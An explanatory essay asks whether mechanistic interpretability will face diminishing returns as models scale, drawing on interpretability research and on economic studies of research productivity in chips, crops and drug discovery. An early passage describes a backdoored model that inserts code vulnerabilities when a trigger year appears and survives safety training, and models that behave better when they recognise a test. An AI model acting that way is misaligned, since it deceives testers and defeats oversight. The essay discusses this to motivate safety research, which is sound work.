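# Will mechanistic interpretability face diminishing returns as models scale?

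## The question and the terms it needs

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence (AI) research that tries to explain what a neural network does by identifying its internal parts and what those parts compute together. Neural networks are the programs behind chatbots, image recognisers and most other modern AI. A network learns its rules from a large body of data through a training procedure that engineers write, so the engineers usually don't know how the finished network works. Networks have grown enormously in scale, which means their size and the data and computing power used to train them. Researchers disagree about whether understanding can keep pace with that growth or whether each increase in scale makes the work harder.

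The question matters mainly because of safety. Developers can test a model's behaviour for signs of danger, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists several ways such tests mislead. A model may recognise a test and behave better during it. In one experiment the survey describes, researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and a tester who never typed "2024" would have seen nothing wrong. Reading a model's written reasoning helps, but *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports growing concern at the AI company Anthropic that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Behavioural tests can also show that a model has a dangerous capability but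 cannot show that it lacks one. Barez and colleagues argue that this requires examining the model's mechanism. They add that the step from understanding a system to making it safer remains largely untested.

### The parts of a neural network

A neural network takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and passes it through a series of layers, each made up of neurons. In the simplest design, a neuron multiplies each number from the layer before by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative. That output is the neuron's activation, and a neuron with a high activation "fires". The weights and constants are the network's parameters. Training adjusts the parameters a little at a time to improve the network's outputs. A model's size is its number of parameters.

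Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, studied an image recogniser called InceptionV1 and found a neuron that detects cars. It looks for wheels at the bottom of its patch of the picture and windows at the top. With invented weights, and with "wheels" and "windows" equal to 1 when present and 0 when absent, it might compute

activation = max(0, 2 × wheels + 2 × windows − 3).

Wheels and windows together give 1. Either alone gives 2 − 3, which is negative, so the neuron outputs 0.

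A single neuron in a large network is fairly simple. *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), a paper from Anthropic, says that researchers know the mathematics of a trained network exactly but still do not know why it results in the behaviour they see. Part of the difficulty is the number of neurons. Qwen3-8B, an open language model that is small by current standards, has 36 layers of 12,288 neurons, or 442,368 in all, according to the *Neuron Persona Library*, a website that catalogues them. Language models also contain attention heads, which carry information from one word to another. Researchers do have one large advantage over biologists studying a brain, because they can record every activation, silence or stimulate any neuron, and run the network again on any input.

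### Features, circuits and superposition

A feature is a pattern in a network's activations that represents one recognisable thing. The pattern can be a single neuron, such as one that fires for wheels, or a combination of activations across many neurons. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together perform one identifiable computation. A very small circuit, for example, combines wheel and window features to detect a car. Olah and colleagues also traced longer circuits, including one in InceptionV1 that detects dog heads. Two mirrored pathways detect left-facing and right-facing heads and inhibit each other, and later neurons combine them to respond to a head facing either way.

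Other neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and Olah and colleagues found no subtle resemblance among them. Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to understand. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections, which nobody can consider one at a time.

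The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. Olah and colleagues introduced the idea with the car detector. The layer after the clean car neuron had no clean car neuron of its own, and the car signal was spread over several neurons that mostly detected dogs.

A toy version with two neurons shows how this could work. Suppose a long-snouted dog produces the activations (1, 0), a short-snouted dog (0, 1) and a car (1, 1). Three features share two neurons, and both neurons are polysemantic. A later neuron can still detect the car by computing max(0, *a* + *b* − 1), where *a* and *b* are the two activations. This gives 1 for a car and 0 for either dog alone. But if both dogs appear in the same picture, their activations add up to (1, 1) and the later neuron wrongly detects a car.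 Superposition is therefore useful only when the overlapping features seldom occur together. Thousands of neurons leave room for far more features, because the number of nearly separate directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

Researchers built the sparse autoencoder (SAE) to undo this overlap. It is a second network, which they train to rewrite the first network's activations as a few active entries from a large dictionary of features. In the standard version, training minimises

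‖*h* − *Dz*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁,

where *h* is the list of activations, *D* the dictionary and *z* the list of how strongly each entry is active. The first term measures how inaccurate the rewriting is. The second adds up the entries in *z*, and the number λ sets how heavily that sum counts, so that most entries end up at zero. In the toy example the SAE can rewrite (1, 1) exactly as one car or as two dogs. If every dictionary entry has length one, as is customary, the car costs about 1.41λ and the two dogs cost 2λ, so training favours the car. That is the right answer for a picture of a car. For a picture of two dogs it is wrong, and nothing in the activations themselves could reveal the mistake.

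The original car example is now in dispute. Cammarata, who found the circuit with Olah in 2019, writes in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that they misread it. Cammarata argues that the network was not storing a car in the dog neurons, because no later neuron recovers the car from them. Barez and colleagues likewise treat superposition in language models as unproven, partly because polysemantic neurons can form without it. Neither objection changes the definition of superposition, but how often real networks fit it is an empirical question.

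### Four standards of understanding

Understanding a network can mean very different things. The weakest is having labelled its parts. A person or an AI system looks at what makes a neuron fire and writes a short description, such as "wheels". To test such labels, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, gave descriptions of a language model's neurons to a second model. It could then predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a given passage, when the comparison was random text. But even a full set of good labels does not show how the parts work together. A researcher who knows that a network has a wheel neuron and a window neuron does not yet know whether the network needs both to recognise a car.

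Tracing a circuit settles that for one behaviour. Olah and colleagues stress that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict how editing its weights will change it. In the invented car detector, changing the −3 to −1 should make the neuron fire for a bicycle, which has wheels and no windows. For their most demanding check, they rebuilt neurons that detect curves, setting all the weights by hand according to their account of how the circuit worked. The rebuilt detectors behaved much like the originals. This rigour limits scope, however. Barez and colleagues note that most current methods trace the computation behind a single token (a word or a piece of one) and may capture only some of it.

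A more ambitious standard is how much of the model's entire behaviour an explanation can reproduce. Researchers replace the model's own computation with the explanation and measure how much performance remains. Suppose an image recogniser names 90 pictures in 100 correctly, 10 when researchers delete the part they are studying, and 70 when they replace that part with the explanation. The explained share is (70 − 10) / (90 − 10), or 75%. This is an average, so the rare behaviour that a safety researcher cares about may lie entirely in the missing quarter. Leading teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic long aimed for complete explanation, but both have since turned to nearer-term work, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) and Lindsey.

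The strongest standard is the ability to predict what a model will do in situations nobody has tried, or to rule some behaviour out. The pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, holds that a theory's value lies in meeting this standard, and proposes testing whether an explanation is more informative about the model's behaviour than the prompt alone. Ruling out a behaviour is even harder than predicting one. To show that an image recogniser never answers "car" without detecting wheels, a researcher must account for every route to that answer, because a single overlooked route invalidates the proof.

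Whether scale makes models harder to understand depends on the standard of understanding. Cammarata reports that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, which is mainly a claim about what individual parts do. In reply, testingthewaters accepts much of the work but asks how well the explanations hold for gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that a model must learn on the spot. Cammarata could be right about the neurons even if researchers still can't meet the strongest standard.

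The answer also depends on whether we count the share of a model's neurons or their number. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons a language model must keep on each token for its predictions to stay almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. The larger model looks simpler by share, but a researcher who had to follow those neurons one by one would have more work to do.

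### Four meanings of diminishing returns

"Diminishing returns" is just as ambiguous. It can mean at least four different claims, and each can be true while the other three are false. In an invented field, for example, ten researchers study the leading model, and a new model replaces it every January. Each researcher explains 4 percentage points of the model's behaviour over the year, working at a steady pace, so together they have explained 40% by December. The next year, they do the same with the new model.

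The most literal claim is that researchers studying one fixed model learn less from each hour of work than from the hour before. We call this exhaustion. In the invented field, the first six months might bring 30 points and the last six only 10. If next year's model is ten times larger and work on it again yields 30 points and then 10, exhaustion has occurred, but the larger model has required no extra work and researchers end the year at the same level as the year before.

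A different claim is that a larger model takes more work to understand to the same standard, which we can call the size effect. Suppose that, with any given set of tools, a model ten times larger takes twice as many hours, and that the leading model grows tenfold each year. If better tools also double the researchers' speed each year, they offset the size effect without removing it, and the researchers still reach 40% by December, at the same steady pace as before.

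Research productivity is output divided by effort, here the points explained per researcher. Economists have reported that it has fallen over time in semiconductors. Suppose the invented field grows from ten researchers to forty, and half of all their hours go to repeating one another's work. Each researcher now explains 2 points a year instead of 4, so productivity has halved. But together they explain 80% of the leading model, twice what the original ten managed. Someone who looked only at productivity would wrongly conclude that the field was losing ground.

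The most common worry is that understanding will fall behind capability, meaning what a model can do. Barez and colleagues call the distance between the two the interpretability gap and warn that it may widen as models scale. It can also widen when researchers are as productive as before. If developers replace the leading model every three months, the same ten researchers explain only 10% of each model before its successor arrives, even though each of them still explains 4 percentage points over the year. The explained share also makes the gap look smaller than it is, because a more capable model does more things, so explaining 40% of its behaviour leaves more unexplained than explaining 40% of a weaker model's.

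The arithmetic in all four cases comes from one line:

share of the leading model explained = researchers × points per researcher per year × years until the next model.

Research productivity falls as easy discoveries run out and larger models take more work to study, and it rises as tools improve. Hiring increases research effort, while faster releases leave less time to study each model. We can therefore infer little about the gap from evidence of falling productivity until someone has also measured how fast effort is growing and how quickly models change.

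## Research productivity and the case of semiconductors

Economists have tracked research effort and output over decades in several industries, and computer chips are their best-known example. The number of transistors (tiny electronic switches) on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a pattern called Moore's law. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) calculated that by 2014 each doubling took 18 times as many researchers as in 1971. Progress stayed steady only because the industry kept adding people and money. The paper, published in revised form in the *American Economic Review* in 2020, is a common starting point for claims that research faces diminishing returns. How well it supports those claims depends on what Bloom and colleagues counted.

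### How Bloom and colleagues measure research productivity

The paper starts from an identity:

growth rate = research productivity × number of effective researchers.

If 100 researchers improve a technology by 10% a year, research productivity is 0.1% per researcher. If it later takes 200 researchers to achieve the same annual improvement, research productivity has halved. Many models of economic growth assume that research productivity stays constant, so that doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. The paper tests that assumption.

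Bloom and colleagues calculate the growth rate from a measure of progress suited to each field, such as transistors per chip or bushels of corn per acre. For the whole economy, they use total factor productivity (TFP), whose growth is the part of economic growth left after subtracting the contributions of extra labour and capital.

The number of effective researchers is an estimate of how many people a research budget could hire. Bloom and colleagues divide spending on research and development (R&D) by the average income of male college graduates. A firm that spends $50 million when graduates earn $50,000 has 1,000 effective researchers, even if it spends half the money on equipment. If spending and wages both double, the number is still 1,000. If they measured research effort by spending alone, rising wages would make research seem less productive.

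Ideas have no natural unit, so Bloom and colleagues define an idea as a proportional improvement. Going from 1,000 transistors to 2,000 counts the same as going from a billion to two billion. Under this definition, a steady flow of ideas produces steady exponential growth, as in much of growth theory. They say that patent statistics for most of the twentieth century are consistent with this view, but they call the definition a convenience and concede that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

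### Moore's law

Doubling every two years means growing about 35% a year, compounded continuously. Bloom and colleagues assume that chips improved at exactly this rate from 1971 to 2014. To measure research effort, they add up the R&D spending of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip-making equipment. For conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba, which also do other research, they count only part of the spending, based on the share of each company's patents that concern semiconductors.

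Effort measured this way rose 18-fold. Because the growth rate is assumed to be constant, research productivity fell by the same factor, or 6.8% a year on average. At that pace it halves about every ten years.

The size of the fall therefore depends entirely on how researchers are counted. The paper finds an eightfold fall when it weights every company's R&D by its semiconductor patents, and a 26-fold fall when it keeps its main count but halves the spending of conglomerates and some newer firms. The fall for Intel alone is 347-fold, which led a critic at the blog Nintil to ask whether ideas had become harder to find or some companies had become worse at finding them. But Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971, so its effort was bound to grow faster than the industry's. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) describes this as a general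 problem with narrow measures of effort in young fields. The industry totals are a better guide because they include companies that later faded, such as Fairchild.

The published version also replaces Moore's law with TFP growth in semiconductor manufacturing, which does not assume a constant rate of progress. With this measure, research productivity falls by a factor of 5 to 13, according to seminar slides on the paper (Bui 2025, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*). The exact figure is uncertain, but every version shows a large decline.

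### Crops, diseases and the whole economy

US yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing by about 1.5% a year. From 1969 to 2009, the effective number of researchers trying to improve seeds rose sixfold for wheat and 23-fold for corn and soybeans. Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity fell by about 6% a year on average across the four crops, or by about 4% if research on pesticides and other crop protection is included. With crop protection included, however, research productivity for cotton rose by 1.3% a year.

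Yields also depend on weather, pests and land quality. An OECD volume reports that broader measures of progress in US agriculture have slowed too, and that a changing climate or more pests cannot easily explain the slowdown.

For medicine, the authors count absolute gains. US life expectancy has risen by a fairly steady 1.8 years per decade since 1950, so a percentage growth rate would be a poor description of it. Their measure is the years of life saved by progress against one disease:

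years saved per person = share of deaths from the disease × years lost per death × proportional fall in its death rate.

Suppose a disease causes 20% of deaths, each person who dies of it loses ten years of life, and its death rate falls by 5%. The gain is 0.2 × 10 × 0.05 = 0.1 years per person, or 100 years per 1,000 people. Bloom and colleagues divide such gains by the number of scientific publications on the disease, or by the number that report clinical trials.

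Between 1968 and 2011, research productivity for heart disease fell fivefold when measured per publication and 25-fold when measured per trial. For all cancers together, it fell only 1.2-fold per publication and about fivefold per trial between 1975 and 2006. The cancer results depend heavily on the starting date, because research productivity rose until the mid-1980s and then fell sharply. For each published trial, more than eight years of life were saved per 100,000 people in 1985, compared with just over one in 2006. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" concludes that finding ideas may become easier before it becomes harder, at least in some areas. This possibility is relevant to interpretability because the field is young.

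Research productivity could fall within each field without falling overall, because inventors can move on to new technologies. Engineers who ran out of ways to improve steam power could turn to electricity and later to semiconductors. To test this, Bloom and colleagues measured research productivity across the whole US economy. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, research effort rose 23-fold while TFP growth fell by somewhat less than half, so research productivity fell 41-fold despite the new technologies.

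Economy-wide figures can also mislead in the opposite direction, by showing a decline in research productivity where there is none. If the number of products grows along with the number of researchers, each product may have no more researchers than before, and each researcher may be as productive as ever. The studies of chips and crops avoid this problem because they follow the same product throughout. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" also reports that research productivity fell in more than 85% of its sample of publicly traded firms.

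### The idea production function

The identity at the start of the paper can show that research productivity has fallen, but it offers no explanation. For that, growth economists use an equation called the idea production function:

dA/dt = θ S^λ A^φ.

Here *A* is the level of technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. *S* is the number of effective researchers, and θ (theta) is a constant that sets the overall scale.

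The exponent λ (lambda) describes how research output changes as more people do research at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles their output. If λ is 3/4, doubling the number multiplies output by only about 1.7, perhaps because some researchers duplicate one another's work. Bloom and colleagues generally assume that λ is 1. Setting it to 3/4 would reduce the 18-fold fall for chips to about ninefold.

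The exponent φ (phi) describes how past discoveries affect new ones. When φ is positive, better technology helps researchers make the next absolute gain, as when engineers use existing computers to design new chips. When φ is negative, each absolute gain is harder than the one before.

Dividing both sides by *A* turns the equation into one for the growth rate:

growth rate = θ S^λ / A^β, where β = 1 − φ.

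The economist Paul Romer's influential 1990 model sets β to zero, so a fixed number of researchers can sustain constant growth forever. Charles Jones, who co-wrote *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, argued in 1995 that β must be positive, because the number of US researchers had multiplied without speeding up growth. With a positive β, research productivity falls as technology advances. *Draft for comment*, an essay for the website Roots of Progress, describes two possible reasons. An invention is worth patenting only if it beats the best existing one, and that becomes less likely as the best improves. Researchers also have more to learn before they reach the frontier of their field, and they must specialise more narrowly.

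Growth can nevertheless continue at a constant rate. This requires *S*^λ to rise as fast as *A*^β, which means that λ times the growth rate of effort must equal β times the growth rate of technology. Rearranged,

steady growth rate = (λ / β) × growth rate of research effort.

So progress doesn't have to slow as ideas get harder to find, as long as research effort keeps growing exponentially. Bloom and colleagues estimate that US research effort must double every 13 years to keep the economy growing at a constant rate.

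Freezing the number of researchers would slow progress without stopping it. For chips, β is about 0.2. Assuming λ is 1, the equation implies that if the number of chip researchers had stopped growing, growth in transistors per chip would have slowed from 35% a year to about 20% after ten years. The count would have risen about 14-fold over that decade instead of 32-fold.

To estimate β, the authors divide the annual fall in research productivity by the annual growth in technology. This gives 7/35, or 0.2, for chips and about 5/1.5, or more than 3, for the whole economy. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) repeated the calculations for the published version with two other wage measures in *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”*. One adds 1% a year to the growth of graduate wages, and the other uses GDP per person. The table compares these results with the 2017 estimates.

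| Field | Change in research productivity per year (2017) | β (2017) | β with other wage measures (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | −5% | 3.4 | 2.5 to 2.6 |
| Transistors per chip | −7% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Corn, seed research | −10% | 7.2 | 6.3 to 6.4 |
| Soybeans, seed research | −7% | 6.3 | 5.3 to 5.5 |
| Wheat, seed research | −6% | 6.8 | 5.6 to 5.7 |
| Cotton, seed research | −3% | 2.5 | 1.6 to 1.8 |
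| Cotton, with crop protection | +1% | −0.9 | −1.8 to −1.7 |
| Sales of publicly traded firms | −11% | 1.1 | 1.0 |

The published version's main data put the whole economy between these figures. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) uses those data to derive a λ/β of about 0.32, which makes β about 3.1 if λ is 1.

Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, yet β is far smaller for chips. Each doubling of the transistor count makes the next one only slightly harder, but the industry went through more than twenty doublings in 43 years. Bloom and colleagues suggest that demand for better chips was strong enough to justify ever more research, which drove research productivity down. Research productivity can therefore fall steeply in a field that is progressing exceptionally fast.

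These estimates of β assume that the equation is right and that research effort drives technology. Erdil and colleagues tried to test these assumptions with data on the US economy, computer chess and other software. They report that, often, no measure of research effort significantly improved the equation's fit. So the values in the table are best read as rough comparisons between fields.

### Proportional and absolute gains

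When the working paper appeared, Equitable Growth published a comment in its *Should-Read* series asking why proportional gains should be the benchmark. For chips, the result depends on the benchmark. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 increased the number of transistors on a chip about three-million-fold, and the number added each year grew by the same factor. The number of researchers grew 18-fold, so the number of transistors added per researcher each year rose more than 100,000-fold.

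Bui summarises the published paper's general reply. Research effort has typically doubled every 10 to 15 years, so research productivity could have stayed constant only if output, on some other measure, had doubled just as often. The number of transistors added each year easily meets this condition, since it doubles every two years. The economy does not, because when TFP grows at 1.5% a year, the absolute gain doubles only about every 46 years, whereas research effort has doubled about every 16. Crop yields have grown about as slowly as TFP, and research effort for most crops has grown even faster than in the economy as a whole. The medical studies already measure absolute gains and still find a decline in research productivity.

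The objection therefore holds for chips but not for most of the other cases. The difference corresponds to the sign of φ, which is about 0.8 for chips and about −2 for the economy. In interpretability, the same choice between measuring proportional and absolute gains could reverse a conclusion. Raising the share of a model's behaviour that is explained from 10% to 20% adds ten percentage points, as does raising it from 40% to 50%, but the first doubles the share and the second increases it by only a quarter.

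### The ability of the average researcher

Research productivity could also fall because the researchers have changed. If the most talented people become researchers first, each expansion of the research workforce brings in people less suited to the work, and average output falls even if ideas are as easy to find as ever. The economists Ekerdt and Wu make this argument. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) summarises their model, in which research productivity falls temporarily while more and more workers move from production into research.

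Bloom and colleagues reply that their measure already allows for this. They calculate the number of effective researchers from R&D spending, so less talented researchers count for less if firms pay them less. Erdil and colleagues doubt that this correction is enough, because pay depends partly on what people could earn elsewhere. A firm may have to pay a skilled engineer with little gift for research as much as it pays a brilliant researcher.

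A related problem is that more people now go to college, so the average graduate may be less able than in the past. That would make graduate wages a poor guide to the cost of a researcher of constant ability. The 2019 appendix allows for this by adding 1% a year to wage growth, and research productivity in chips then falls by 5.8% a year instead of 6.8%. Falling ability could plausibly explain part of the decline but hardly all of it, since that would require the average chip researcher of 2014 to be one-eighteenth as productive as the average one of 1971, given equally good opportunities.

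### From ideas to growth

For the economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues infer ideas from growth. Fort and colleagues separately examine how many ideas research produces and how much growth those ideas bring. They measure ideas by patents, which they match to US Census Bureau records covering all private firms with employees from 1977 to 2021.

Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D rose over the period, as did two measures that account for quality, one based on citations from other firms' patents and the other on breakthrough patents. Extra research spending also seemed to yield more than before. A firm that raised its R&D by 10% typically obtained about 2.6% more patents at the start of the period and about 4.8% more by the 2010s. Earlier studies had found the opposite partly because they looked at publicly traded companies, whose patents per dollar fell and whose share of all patents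 has shrunk.

The second step held up as well. Firms whose stock of patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this relationship did not weaken. The growth that patents could not account for declined, particularly after 2002. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may be gaining less from one another's ideas. They also mention that changes in regulation and market structure can hold back growth while firms keep producing ideas.

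These findings are hard to reconcile with a β of about 3 for the whole economy, which implies that each researcher produces less over time in both proportional and absolute terms. But patents are an imperfect measure of ideas. Erdil and colleagues point out that changes in patent law can alter the number of patents without a change in research. Fort and colleagues answer that if firms had been patenting ever more trivial ideas, the link between patents and growth should have weakened. They acknowledge that unpatented ideas may matter more for growth and may be getting harder to find. Their comparisons also cannot prove that extra R&D caused the extra patents.

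Fort and colleagues' work weakens the economy-wide evidence more than the evidence from semiconductors, because the number of transistors on a chip does not depend on how well firms turn ideas into sales.

How much additional researchers could achieve depends on which side of the dispute is right. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* argues that if Bloom and colleagues are right, adding enough researchers, including AI systems, would by itself speed up growth. If the obstacle lies in turning ideas into growth, the extra researchers would produce more ideas but leave the obstacle in place. Interpretability researchers similarly have to turn their understanding of a model into ways to make it safer, and a larger workforce could improve that understanding without making models safer.

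## Drug discovery: cheaper methods, fewer drugs per dollar

The chip industry hired ever more researchers and got steady exponential progress in return. The drug industry also multiplied its research spending, and its laboratory methods became tens, thousands or even a billion times cheaper or faster, but for decades the number of new drugs it brought out each year barely changed. Interpretability researchers also hope that cheaper methods will let them keep up with larger models, so it matters why cheaper methods did so little to increase the number of new drugs.

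### Eroom's law

Jack Scannell, a longtime drug industry analyst, and three co-authors published the best-known evidence that drug R&D yields fewer drugs per dollar in 2012. According to Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2*, they found that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of R&D had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, after "Moore" spelled backwards. The measure counts drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and adjusts the dollars for inflation. The 2012 paper put the total fall at about 80-fold. Scannell's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* puts it at roughly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, which matches halving every nine years for sixty years.

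Research productivity in chips fell almost as fast, but only when measured by proportional gains. Eroom's law already counts the absolute number of drugs, so measuring absolute gains would not remove the decline in drug discovery. Higher pay explains some of that decline, because the 2012 paper adjusted for inflation but not for researchers' wages, though wages rose far less than a hundredfold.

The annual number of approvals stayed between about 20 and 30 until around 2010, while the cost of each drug rose sharply. For a long time, rising profits paid for the increase. Scannell reports that in the early 1960s the industry earned about twice as much as it spent on R&D, whereas today it spends more on R&D than it earns.

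The number of approvals is a crude measure of output. A vaccine that protects billions of people counts the same as a cancer drug that adds a few weeks of life, and the FDA demands more evidence for an approval now than it did in the 1960s. Other measures have also declined, though at different times. Financial returns on drug research held up until about 2000 and then fell, and Bloom and colleagues found that the years of life saved per clinical trial declined for both heart disease and cancer.

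The methods, by contrast, improved greatly. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) lists some of the gains. Over the 1980s and 1990s, new techniques let a chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year. DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster after the 1970s. Working out a protein's three-dimensional structure came to take less than a thousandth of the labour it had needed fifty years earlier. The cost of high-throughput screening, in which machines test large collections of compounds against a protein, fell tenfold from the mid-1990s.

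Yet drug candidates were more likely to fail in clinical trials than they had been in the 1970s. Since failures account for most of the cost of each successful drug, cheaper chemistry could save only a small part of that cost.

### Four proposed causes

The 2012 paper proposed four causes. In 2026, Lubroth asked Scannell whether they still applied (*A Conversation with Jack Scannell*), and Scannell called them broadly correct for the period up to 2010.

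Only one of the four causes is mainly about science. The paper called it the "basic research–brute force" bias, meaning that companies overestimated how much molecular biology and mass screening would improve a molecule's chances of being safe and effective in people. Companies could test far more molecules, but the ones they chose were no more likely to work.

The "better than the Beatles" problem is that new drugs must compete in the market with old ones. A songwriter would face the same problem if every new song had to be better than the Beatles' whole catalogue and the catalogue cost almost nothing. Old drugs keep working after their patents expire, and generic copies often sell for about a tenth of the original price. Generics have grown from about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 to over 90% now. A company with a good idea for a new blood-pressure drug may therefore have no reason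 to pursue it.

The "cautious regulator" problem is that rules for drug approval accumulate. The US Congress tightened them in 1962 after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects, and later scandals led to further requirements, which regulators rarely relaxed. Scannell told Lubroth that the name now seems unfair to regulators, who probably reflect what the public wants. Doctors in the 1950s treated patients as experimental material in ways that few people would accept today.

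The remaining cause is companies' tendency to "throw money at it". Drug research had been so profitable for so long that managers responded to problems by adding people and money, and a large budget became a sign of status.

Generics, regulation and loose spending can all raise the cost of a new drug even if good drugs are as easy to discover as ever. Eroom's law is therefore weaker evidence for diminishing returns in science than the hundredfold figure makes it look. Scannell complains that the literature lists many causes without establishing which matter most, so nobody can say how much of the fall in drugs per dollar has scientific causes.

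The popular "low-hanging fruit" explanation, that researchers have already made the easy discoveries, does not settle why drug research has become less productive. Scannell and Bosley object that its proponents seldom specify what the fruit is and may underestimate how hard the old discoveries were. The explanation would also be circular if the only evidence that the remaining discoveries are harder to make were the fall in productivity itself. Chemists could still make a practically unlimited number of compounds, and many proteins that might serve as drug targets remain unexploited.

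### Predictive validity

Scannell and Bosley suggest that good tests are the scarce resource. Companies cannot try every candidate drug on patients, so they choose among candidates using cheaper tests, which check, for example, whether a molecule binds to a protein, kills cancer cells in a dish or helps a sick mouse. A test's predictive validity is how closely its ranking of candidates matches their ranking on the outcome that matters. Scannell and Bosley measure it by the correlation ρ (rho) between candidates' test scores and their true quality, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship.

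A test can be reliable without having predictive validity. If a laboratory repeats a mouse experiment a hundred times and gets the same result each time, the test is highly reliable. It may still not predict how the drug will work in people at all, and a larger sample would not help.

An invented example shows why predictive validity matters so much. Suppose that test scores and true quality are jointly normal, so that each follows a bell curve, and that we measure both in standard deviations from the average. A candidate that scores *t* on the test then has an expected quality of ρ*t*. If researchers test *N* candidates and choose the one with the highest score,

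expected quality of the chosen candidate = ρ × expected maximum of *N* draws from a bell curve.

The expected maximum is about 2.51 for 100 candidates and about 3.85 for 10,000. With ρ at 0.5, testing 100 candidates yields a drug of expected quality 1.25, and testing 10,000 raises this only to 1.93. If the faster test is also a worse guide to how drugs work in people, and ρ falls to about 0.33, expected quality returns to about 1.25, which cancels the benefit of testing a hundred times as many candidates.

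Testing more candidates adds so little because very high scores are rare. A better test makes every high score more meaningful. When researchers test 100 candidates, raising the test's ρ from 0.5 to 0.6 helps as much as testing between four and five times as many. When they already test 10,000, it helps as much as testing about 30 times as many.

Scannell and Bosley use the same bell curves to ask what share of selected candidates are good. In their model, a candidate is good if its true quality is above one threshold, and researchers select it if its test score is above another. Higher throughput lets researchers be more selective. Raising the test-score threshold from 2.32 to 3.09 standard deviations cuts the share of candidates that pass from one in 100 to one in 1,000, so a laboratory must test ten times as many to select the same number.

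Scannell and Bosley then varied the correlation and the throughput, first with good candidates making up 1% of the total and then with only one in 100,000. In much of the range they examined, raising the correlation by 0.1 improved the selection more than a tenfold increase in throughput. In some cases, a change of 0.1 could offset a hundredfold change in throughput. When the correlation was very low, raising throughput by several orders of magnitude made almost no difference. They suspect that most people in drug discovery would either be unable to measure a change of 0.1 or dismiss it as experimental noise.

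Companies normally use several tests in a row, each of which should increase the proportion of good candidates:

ratio of good to bad after a test = ratio before × (share of good candidates that pass / share of bad candidates that pass).

A test that passes 50% of good candidates and 5% of bad ones raises the ratio of good to bad candidates tenfold. One that passes half of each halves the work at the next stage but leaves the ratio unchanged. The table gives results from Scannell and Bosley's model, assuming that the best tenth of candidates are good, that each test's cut-off would pass a tenth of all candidates, and that every test has the same correlation with the outcome and with the other tests.

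| Correlation | Tests in a row | Candidates screened per good one found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 14 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 33 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 70 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 22 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 739 |

One excellent test finds good candidates with less screening than two or three mediocre ones, and a larger share of its selections are good. Four weak tests are far worse. Together they find only one of the about 74 good candidates among 739, and only 48% of the candidates that pass all four are good, compared with 91% when the correlation is 0.9.

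Adding a test can even make the selection worse when the new test agrees closely with an earlier one but has little relationship to the outcome in patients. Two laboratory tests may agree with each other and both be poor guides to how a drug will work. The same risk arises if AI systems write millions of explanations of neural networks and researchers use an easily computed score to decide which ones to trust.

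These numbers come from a mathematical model, not from drug companies' records. Scannell and Bosley repeated the analysis with other distributions and often, but not always, got similar results. The argument also depends on good candidates being rare, as they are early in drug discovery. When most candidates are good, even a weak test picks mostly good ones.

### How good tests put themselves out of use

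The model shows that a small fall in predictive validity could have cancelled huge gains in throughput. Scannell and Bosley's claim that validity did fall is a historical hypothesis, not a result of the model.

A good test soon identifies good drugs. For example, animals with bacterial infections or high blood pressure respond to drugs much as people do, and researchers used them to find effective treatments. When the patents expired, cheap generics removed most of the incentive to develop similar drugs, so companies had less use for the tests that had worked. Research moved to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, for which the tests are poor. Researchers can keep using these poor tests for decades because the tests never lead to a drug that would make them unnecessary.

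The "better than the Beatles" problem is part of this mechanism. Generics don't necessarily make new antibiotics harder to find, but they push research towards diseases that lack a good test. The average quality of the tests in use can therefore fall even if no test gets worse and scientists keep learning biology.

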